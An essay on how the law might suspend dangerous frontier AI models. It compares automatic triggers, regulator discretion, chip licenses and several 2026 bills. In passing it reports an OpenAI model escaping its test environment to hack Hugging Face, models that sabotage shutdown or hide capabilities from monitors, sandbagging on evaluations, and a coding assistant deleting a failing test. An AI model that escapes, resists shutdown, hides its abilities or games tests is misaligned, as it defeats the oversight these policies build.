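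The US version of the proposal would put the regulator under commissioners from both parties with staggered terms, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is another way of dealing with time inconsistency. Many governments tackled inflation by giving independent central banks control of interest rates, which the banks still set using their judgment, rather than by writing a formula into law. In the US version, ControlAI also mistakenly writes that nobody should develop or deploy a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, permits only the systems that nobody can show to be safe. A regulator would see what the sentence was supposed to mean, but fixing the same mistake in an automatic trigger might take an amendment.

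ControlAI also drafted a bill on superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the British Parliament. Private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### A trigger that would fire on the first day

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders and Casar bill from September 2026, leaves less to officials. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department. An administration that disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by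 leaving posts empty.

The bill's nearest equivalent to an automatic trigger is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, even inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers by getting around restrictions, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and being able to modify its own functions.

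Reason opposes the bill, but its main objection relies on what the sponsors have said. In September they said that models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, leading developers would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Lawyers could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. But as Reason points out, a system that automates research has the trait regardless of how much it speeds that research up.

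The sponsors might welcome this result, since they want a pause, but it conflicts with the commitment argument for two reasons. A threat can change what developers do only if they can avoid the penalty, and a developer whose existing models break the law can avoid it only by shutting them down. And when most of an industry is in violation, prosecutors have to choose whom to prosecute first, which gives them the discretion that the list was supposed to remove.

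The penalties make that choice even harder. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's plan, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Officials who hesitate to interrupt a popular service for a week would presumably hesitate even more to destroy the company behind it.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the bill faces long odds in Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A single prohibition would be easier to write as a trigger than six. It would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement, a term that the existing bill uses once without defining, according to Reason.

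### Chips that need permission to run

The most automatic proposals put the enforcement into the chips that train and run AI models. In O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a chip license is a digital key that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. It is separate from the legal permission that a developer holds, though a government could issue the first only to companies that have the second. It would work like this:

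1. The issuer writes a license that names one chip and states how much computation it may do, then signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, held in memory that the owner cannot alter. It rejects a license meant for another chip, or one with a lower serial number than the last license it used, so owners can't copy or reuse them.
3. A meter on the chip counts its use, for example in clock cycles.
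4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new license.

Intel already sells something similar, requiring customers to buy licenses that unlock extra functions on certain chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains why the license has to expire. A government could not rely on sending a chip an order to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order. If the license expires, the regulator can in effect revoke it by not issuing the next one.

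Petrie and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such hardware. A general ruleset is usually the same for everyone, so whoever sets it can't easily turn it against one company. Discretionary enforcement targets a particular company or device, and can respond to things a chip cannot detect, such as a failed audit. They count time-limited licenses as discretionary because someone has to decide whether to renew them, even though the expiry is automatic.

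Every renewal therefore tempts the regulator to give in, as in the flood plain example. A regulator that was unwilling to suspend a popular model in March will probably sign its renewal in April. But if the agency delays, the chips stop, whereas under an ordinary license the model would keep running. This could cause serious problems if the agency closed during a budget dispute, because the chips might stop for every developer at once. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline that always permits some safe or small-scale computation, which they compare to a bill of rights.

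A ruleset comes closer to a real trigger. Chips could require tests at regular intervals during training and block further training once a model exceeded a capability threshold, with no official involved. Owners could also irrevocably commit their own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, and rival companies or countries could each do this on condition that the other did the same. But someone must be able to update the rules, so the commitment is only as firm as the update process. One government under pressure could loosen a ruleset fairly easily, but this would be much harder if several governments all had to agree.

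The tests and chip controls are not ready. According to Petrie and colleagues, making tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained its model to underperform on them. O'Gara and colleagues write that redesigned chips could take several years to reach production, while factories make growing numbers of chips without these controls. Owners would have strong reasons to tamper with the hardware, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training.

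### Repeal and waiver

Supporters of automatic triggers can argue that it is harder for Congress to let a developer off than for a regulator. A regulator can do it by doing nothing, and outsiders may never know. Congress can repeal any trigger it enacts, so a skeptic might say that a trigger only moves the temptation from the regulator to the legislature, but repeal ordinarily takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, all in public.

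Kydland and Prescott wanted economic rules to be simple, so that people would notice when a government departed from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that changes to the rules take effect only after two years. That would be a very long time to keep a badly chosen AI threshold, but a delay of a month or two might be enough for the first complaints to die down.

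Legislators can also bar officials from ending a halt. Sanders tried this in a separate bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on AI data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that keeps the moratorium in place until Congress passes AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. No agency could let the moratorium lapse, though Congress could still end it with a one-sentence law.

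The US budget cuts of 2013 suggest that automatic triggers can survive a good deal of opposition. In 2011 Congress scheduled across-the-board cuts meant to be so unpleasant that the two parties would agree on something better first. They failed to agree, and the cuts took effect in March 2013 although hardly anyone wanted them. But when the cuts put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave in April and flights were delayed across the country, Congress passed a law within a week to get the controllers back to work. Most of the other cuts stayed in force for the rest of that fiscal year.

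A suspended AI model with millions of users would be more like the delayed flights than the rest of the budget. Triggers would probably last longer if they applied before release, when few people depend on the model, but that is also when a regulator can most easily act without a trigger. For a model already in wide use, a milder automatic step, such as a freeze on new customers, might be more likely to survive than a complete shutdown.

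## The case for regulator discretion

An automatic freeze on new customers is milder than an automatic shutdown, but both require legislators to choose the response years before anyone has seen the problem. People who favor discretion expect those choices to be bad. They think a suspension should depend on facts that are known only once the problem occurs, such as who can exploit a dangerous ability and who would suffer if the model went offline.

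The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made decisions like this for decades. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), uses the term "approval regulation" for systems in which a company must run experiments on its product and the government then decides whether the results justify a license. US law requires a drug to be safe and effective but doesn't define safety as a number. FDA reviewers accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would reject in a sleeping pill.

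### Dangers that nobody listed

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application. Under the law at the time, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept objecting that the safety data were inadequate, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She first worried about nerve damage and later asked about use in pregnancy. When doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961, it was still not on general sale in the United States.

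In 1960, no rule required companies to test drugs for birth defects, so a list of triggers written that year would probably have allowed thalidomide onto the market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had not predicted the birth defects either, but she could refuse approval because the evidence of safety was thin, without having to identify a specific danger.

A recent AI bill shows how hard such lists are to write. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation of the model's hacking abilities. Days after the news broke, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered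 incident". The definition excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face hack.

The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers need to provoke bad behavior without risking a shutdown order. Government lawyers could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", which the model had left. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

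Legislators could try to avoid such gaps with a very broad category, as the same bill does. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that a program appears to work. An automatic trigger with that wording would quickly shut down most of the industry. The wording is workable only because the Secretary "may" issue an order and can therefore ignore trivial cases.

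Another approach is to make novelty a legal test. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed this for incident reporting in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have added a test of whether an incident involves "failure modes not previously observed" in systems based on machine learning. That seems a reasonable ground for reporting an incident but a poor one for automatically suspending a license, because new models fail in new ways all the time, most of these failures are harmless, and somebody has to work out which ones matter.

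Discretion lets a regulator act on an unforeseen danger the day it appears, without waiting for Congress to amend the list of triggers, though it doesn't help the regulator notice the danger beforehand.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a law sets a capability threshold at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and two models reach it in the same month. Model A is available only to 400 hospitals and security firms whose identities its developer has checked. Model B is available to anyone with a credit card, and a method for getting around its safeguards is circulating online.

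| One month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to use the model for an attack | 2 | 100 |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 5% | 60% |
| Average damage from each of those | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage if the model stays in service | $1 million | $600 million |
| Cost to users of a suspension | $40 million | $150 million |

The expected damage is the product of the first three rows, so for Model B it is 100 × 0.60 × $10 million = $600 million. Suspending Model A would cost $40 million to prevent $1 million in expected damage, while suspending Model B would cost $150 million to prevent $600 million. A regulator that judged both cases correctly would suspend only Model B, for a total monthly cost of $151 million: $150 million for the suspension and $1 million in expected damage from Model A. An automatic trigger would suspend both and cost $190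 million.

The trigger still costs much less than leaving both models in service, which would cost $601 million. If *f* is the chance that the regulator leaves Model B running, discretion costs 151 + 450*f* in millions of dollars. It costs less than the trigger only when *f* is below 39/450, or about 9%. But that threshold depends heavily on how much people need Model A. If hospitals relied on Model A to keep attackers out, and suspending it cost $400 million, the trigger would cost $550 million. Discretion would then cost less than the trigger as long as *f* was below about 89%.

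A more elaborate trigger could separate these two models, for example by firing only when a model is open to the public and someone has published a way around its safeguards. But the key numbers in the table, 5% and 60%, are estimates that could change overnight. Researchers might find a way around Model A's safeguards too, or the method for Model B might work only on harmless requests. Supporters of discretion would rather have a regulator investigate these possibilities than rely on a formula.

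The regulator could also let Model B return with its abilities unchanged if the developer began checking its customers' identities. Those checks might reduce attempted attacks from 100 a month to 5, and the expected damage to $30 million, which is much less than the cost of keeping the model offline.

The FDA used similar discretion with Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The manufacturers withdrew it in February 2005, three months after approval, because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. In June 2006 the FDA let it back on the market on condition that doctors and patients enrolled in a monitoring program. The drug was no safer, but the safeguards were better, and patients with few other options had told the agency they would accept the risk.

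### The harm a halt can do

A suspension may cut off people who are using a model to protect others. In October 2026 someone using OpenAI's tools found a security flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Elle Smith cites this in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) as an example of how much cyber defenders need the best models. Attackers generally lose less from a suspension because they can switch to another model, including ones that anyone can download, while a hospital that has built a model into its security systems can't replace it quickly.

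Smith also cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, relative to the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The figures don't show that an attack succeeded because a defender had to wait for a model. Suddenly losing a model already in use would probably be worse than getting it late, but there is very little evidence on how much worse.

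If a halt is costly, the natural response is to stop only as much as necessary. The Lieu-Moran bill would have Homeland Security consider a graduated set of measures:

- slowing the model down, or limiting users' access or the computing power it gets
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

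The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

A narrow measure is possible only if the developer has built the means to carry it out. In June 2026 the US government barred only foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but Anthropic cut off every user because it couldn't verify nationality in real time, Roll Call reported.

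If regulators weigh the harm a suspension would cause before ordering one, developers have an incentive to become indispensable, which is the problem that supporters of triggers complain about. But if hospitals can switch to a backup, such as last year's model, within an hour, suspending this year's model does much less harm, and the regulator's threat to suspend it becomes more believable. A duty to maintain backups would therefore make discretion work better, and it would also make an automatic trigger less harmful.

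### How these powers are worded

Two of the four measures below are bills before a legislature, and one is only a model text. The EU's is already law.

| Measure | What allows officials to act | What they can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93, EU AI Act | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | Anything up to recalling the model | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | A listed incident has occurred | Anything "proportionate", up to a shutdown | Not enacted |
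| Government clause, UK | The developer supplies an essential service | Inspect, test, order tests, and punish refusal | Bill still before Parliament |
| Center for AI Policy bill, US | An emergency | Halt an AI project | Model text from 2024 |

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the last of these as the most extreme case. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article attaches no such condition to a recall. Read literally, the article requires less evidence to remove a model than to have it fixed. But EU courts require official measures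 to be proportionate, so they would probably overturn a recall based on weak evidence if it were challenged.

Before the Commission makes a request under Article 93, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer can use that dialogue to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it does not appear to have ordered any model off the market.

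**The AI Kill Switch Act.** The Lieu-Moran bill would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Homeland Security would update both definitions every year. Apart from loss of control, the bill lists three kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
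- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company would have to obey while it appealed, preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm its compliance, which the department would then verify. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one, so the model's return would also depend on the Secretary's judgment.

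Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay that for a long time. But the department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill gives officials less room to prevent harm than its sponsors suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred". If a test showed that a model could help someone design a pathogen, the Secretary could not order a shutdown on that basis alone. A trigger tied to the test result could stop the model before anyone used it. The bill is H.R. 9917 and is in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It will expire when this Congress ends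 in early January unless it passes first.

In October 2026 the British government proposed adding a clause on AI developers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Elle Smith, the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. It could apply to a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords will take up the bill again on December 7.

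By that description, the clause is mainly a power to investigate, with sanctions for refusing to cooperate. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the same bill that is closer to a suspension power. The amendment, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations to create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency".

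The 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, goes furthest toward a full licensing system. A new agency would issue separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment, and would score each application against a set of criteria instead of a fixed checklist. The government could also halt a project in an emergency.

One sympathetic reviewer defended the emergency powers by arguing that no president would wait for Congress to pass a law if an AI system posed an imminent threat to the country, so it is better to set out the power openly beforehand. The reviewer admitted that officials with emergency powers may invent emergencies to use them. Another reader noticed that the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but had to make formal findings before loosening them. This would reduce the risk of officials quietly being lenient with developers,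 but it would not help a developer whose permit the agency had refused for poor reasons.

### Whether the regulator would know enough

All of this depends on the regulator being able to tell Model A from Model B, but the developer knows far more about its own model and has an incentive to describe it favorably.

Governments can hire their own experts. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's minister for AI, says that the country's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own models. Narayan was defending his own policy, and the institute tests models but does not have to decide whether to shut them down. Still, a regulator that could call on a staff of that size would not have to rely entirely on what developers tell it.

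A regulator can also bring in outside experts. According to Lawfare, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts from a scientific panel to evaluate a model and demand access to the model and its source code. Developers that refuse face fines.

The best way to deal with a regulator's limited knowledge may be to put the burden of proof on the developer. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, knew less about thalidomide than its manufacturer did, but she only had to judge whether the company's evidence was good enough. An AI regulator could do the same before release. After release, a regulator usually has to show that something is wrong, which takes much more knowledge. Legislators could keep the burden on the developer with the kind of license that Anderljung and colleagues propose, which lasts only while the developer shows that it complies. Officials might still hesitate to suspend a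 popular model.

Carpenter himself doubts that the FDA's methods would transfer easily. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell point out that the product is hard even to define because developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. The possible harms are also much more uncertain than a drug's. FDA reviewers can count side effects in a clinical trial, but nobody can run a trial to see how often a model causes a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from better tests and from experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

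Regulators need experience to use discretion well, and this may be the hardest requirement for an AI regulator to meet. The FDA approves about fifty new drugs a year and reviews many more applications, so its staff get plenty of practice. An AI regulator would see far fewer serious cases, so it would have to develop its judgment on smaller matters, such as incident investigations and disputes over safeguards.

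## Discretion bounded by statute

A legislature can let an inexperienced regulator suspend a model and still limit how it uses that power. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a detailed example of this approach, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

The bill grew out of a broader draft from June. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support that draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes co-sponsor Erin Houchin on that week's news of a model's escape, evidently the Hugging Face hack.

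LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on July 23. A revised text has followed, but Congress has enacted neither version, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends.

### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

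- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

This avoids two problems with the Lieu-Moran kill switch bill. The Secretary could act on a risk before any incident occurred, so a worrying test result might be enough. The definition also has no exception for testing, so the Secretary could count the Hugging Face hack as evidence.

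Because the $1 billion threshold applies to single attacks, it can exclude a model that causes much more damage in total. Model B, the openly sold hacking model in the earlier example, caused an expected $600 million in damage a month, or $7.2 billion a year, but its attacks averaged $10 million each. Section 8 would not apply unless the Secretary had evidence that a single attack might cause more than $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people.

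The word "imminent", on the other hand, may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself could be years away. On that reading, a model that can help someone design a pathogen already qualifies. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but until one did, the Secretary would have plenty of discretion.

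The bill requires the Secretary to put the finding in writing, with the supporting facts and the principal reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must first apply them in a technical assessment, but a Secretary who publishes no methods does not have to do one. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but need not follow the advice.

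The Secretary can limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access, and to the period when particular safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore ban Model B until its developer started checking customers' identities. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by slightly altering the model. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones carry up to ten years in prison.

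### The calendar of a suspension

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent, and must then explain why in writing. The deadlines in the FRONTIER Act run as follows if each side uses all its time:

| Day | Event |
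|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, 30 days after the request |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses, and so on every 90 days |

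A developer benefits from requesting a hearing early, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the order ends by day 38. If it waits until day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, and the order could last the full 45 days.

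The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after the developer has received a hearing decision or let the deadline for requesting a hearing pass. If the Secretary has not ruled on a hearing request by day 45, the suspension therefore ends, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

Keeping a model off the market for a year would take four written findings, one for the final order and one for each of the three renewals, on or before days 135, 225 and 315. Each renewal finding must be new and based on the facts at the time. This protects developers from a suspension that continues only through neglect, but it also lets a reluctant Secretary end a suspension by doing nothing, because the developer can switch the model back on once the order expires. A chip license works the other way, since the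 chip stops when the license expires.

The rules on lifting an order are much firmer than the rules on imposing one. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no judge will rule on whether the evidence justified it. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, half of it from one model, would lose about $3 billion in revenue from a 45-day suspension of that model.

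The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge mainly asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a sensible explanation. A judge who would have decided differently may still have to uphold the order. The suspension continues during the case unless the court pauses it.

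### The only federal route

Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. If Congress also passed the kill switch bill, Homeland Security could not use it against such a risk unless the bill expressly referred to section 8.

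Without this clause, a Secretary who wanted to avoid the 45-day deadline or the requirement for written findings could ask another department to act under a different law.

But whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting, and governments often have more than one. An official could call a restriction an export control, and the developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause also does not limit other powers when the danger falls below the bill's figures. If another statute let the government restrict Model B, officials could use it without the deadlines, so they would be freer to act against a smaller danger than against a larger one.

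### Mandatory steps around an optional suspension

The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice to the Secretary but make several steps around it mandatory. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, a private organization that assesses how they handle catastrophic risks. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

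| Situation | What the bill requires or allows |
|---|---|
| A verifier's plan for assessing developers proves materially misleading, or it loses its independence from the industry | The Under Secretary must revoke its license |
| A verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours |
| The Secretary receives the referral | The Secretary may suspend the model or do nothing |
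| The developer meets the conditions for ending a suspension | The Secretary must lift it |

The revocations are only partly automatic, because the Under Secretary must first judge whether a plan was "materially" misleading. Once the Under Secretary finds that it was, the verifier loses its license. No equivalent rule applies to a developer whose model might kill thousands of people.

The Secretary doesn't have to answer the verifier. The bill requires written reasons for suspending a model but not for declining to, and the Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress has to cover the orders issued but not the referrals turned down. State attorneys general can sign up to receive referrals, so a refusal might not stay secret, but the bill gives them no power to suspend the model. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days would make decisions not to suspend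 much easier to detect, without limiting the Secretary's discretion.

The bill also includes a requirement similar to a license. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the government cannot reject the statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would worry a large company more than the fine.

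### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic gave some congressional offices a different draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The 37-page text is unfinished, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Its findings section is empty, and some penalties and deadlines are still in brackets. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and have outside evaluators grade them every 180 days.

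Both bills set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces those figures to California's laws. The bills differ mainly in who can order a suspension. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, which the court could do for an initial 45 days.

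Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to suspend, whereas a judge under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable.

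In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered Anthropic's policy framework, and the company seemed to want something stronger than the October draft. The draft keeps a power to block deployments but gives it to a judge.

Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. He credits it with better rules on company security and with covering escaped models and automated AI research.

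Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the court would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model running. He also pointed out that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more worried about the evaluators. Because they could certify themselves, he expected them to compete for business by offering developers cheap and undemanding audits.

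Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. He says the government already did this with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that the developer could quickly challenge in court.

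Anthropic's draft bill requires court review before a suspension, while the FRONTIER Act can keep most challenges out of court for 45 days. A law could instead let the Secretary suspend a model immediately and require a judge to review the evidence within, say, five days.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts could act quickly, as they do in emergencies involving workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. He accepted that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used" and said the company would keep discussing it.

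Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws so that states could still help set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company can shut down its models. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage figures.

The company's position has since moved further. In late November its chief executive set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that any federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic does not appear to have published a new version of the clause on blocking models.

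One of Amodei's proposals is close to an automatic trigger. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that he wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. The legal wait would apply to every new model, so nobody would have to find that a particular model was dangerous.

### What the extra step costs

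The argument for going to court first is strongest when the government may be acting in bad faith. A Secretary could suspend a model to punish the company for criticizing the president, and 45 days might be long enough to do lasting damage. A judge has much less reason to punish the company for that. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", though he thinks the company is now protecting itself at the public's expense.

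A court cannot correct forbearance, because only the Commerce Department can bring the case. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, the regulator recognized 90% of dangerous models. Suppose it acts on 90% of those, and the court grants 85% of its justified requests. The share of dangerous models that are suspended is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 69%. The expected loss from the rest is 5 × 0.3115, or about 1.56 units per case, compared with 1.475 for an automatic trigger.

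That is worse than the automatic trigger, even if the court rejects every wrongful suspension. Without the court, the loss under the same regulator is about 1.08. These figures are based on the assumption that wrongful suspensions are honest mistakes and do fairly little harm. A reader who expects the government to abuse the power would need to assume that they are more common and more harmful.

The outcome would also depend heavily on how certain the judge had to be. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and a suspension costs $3 billion, suspending breaks even at a 3% chance of disaster. A judge who required proof that disaster was more likely than not would refuse every request where the chance was between 3% and 50%, even though suspending would be worth the cost. Calvin's objection also applies here, because a judge who weighs the $3 billion but overlooks the $100 billion will almost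 never suspend a license.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most advanced models before release. But in a commentary on the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead without the results if CAISI missed its deadline.

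Khan argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. If five companies each released a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 models a year to evaluate. If it could finish only 20 evaluations in time, ten models would reach the public before their evaluations were complete, and the developers would have done nothing wrong. More money for CAISI would fix the delays but would not let it stop a model that failed its evaluation.

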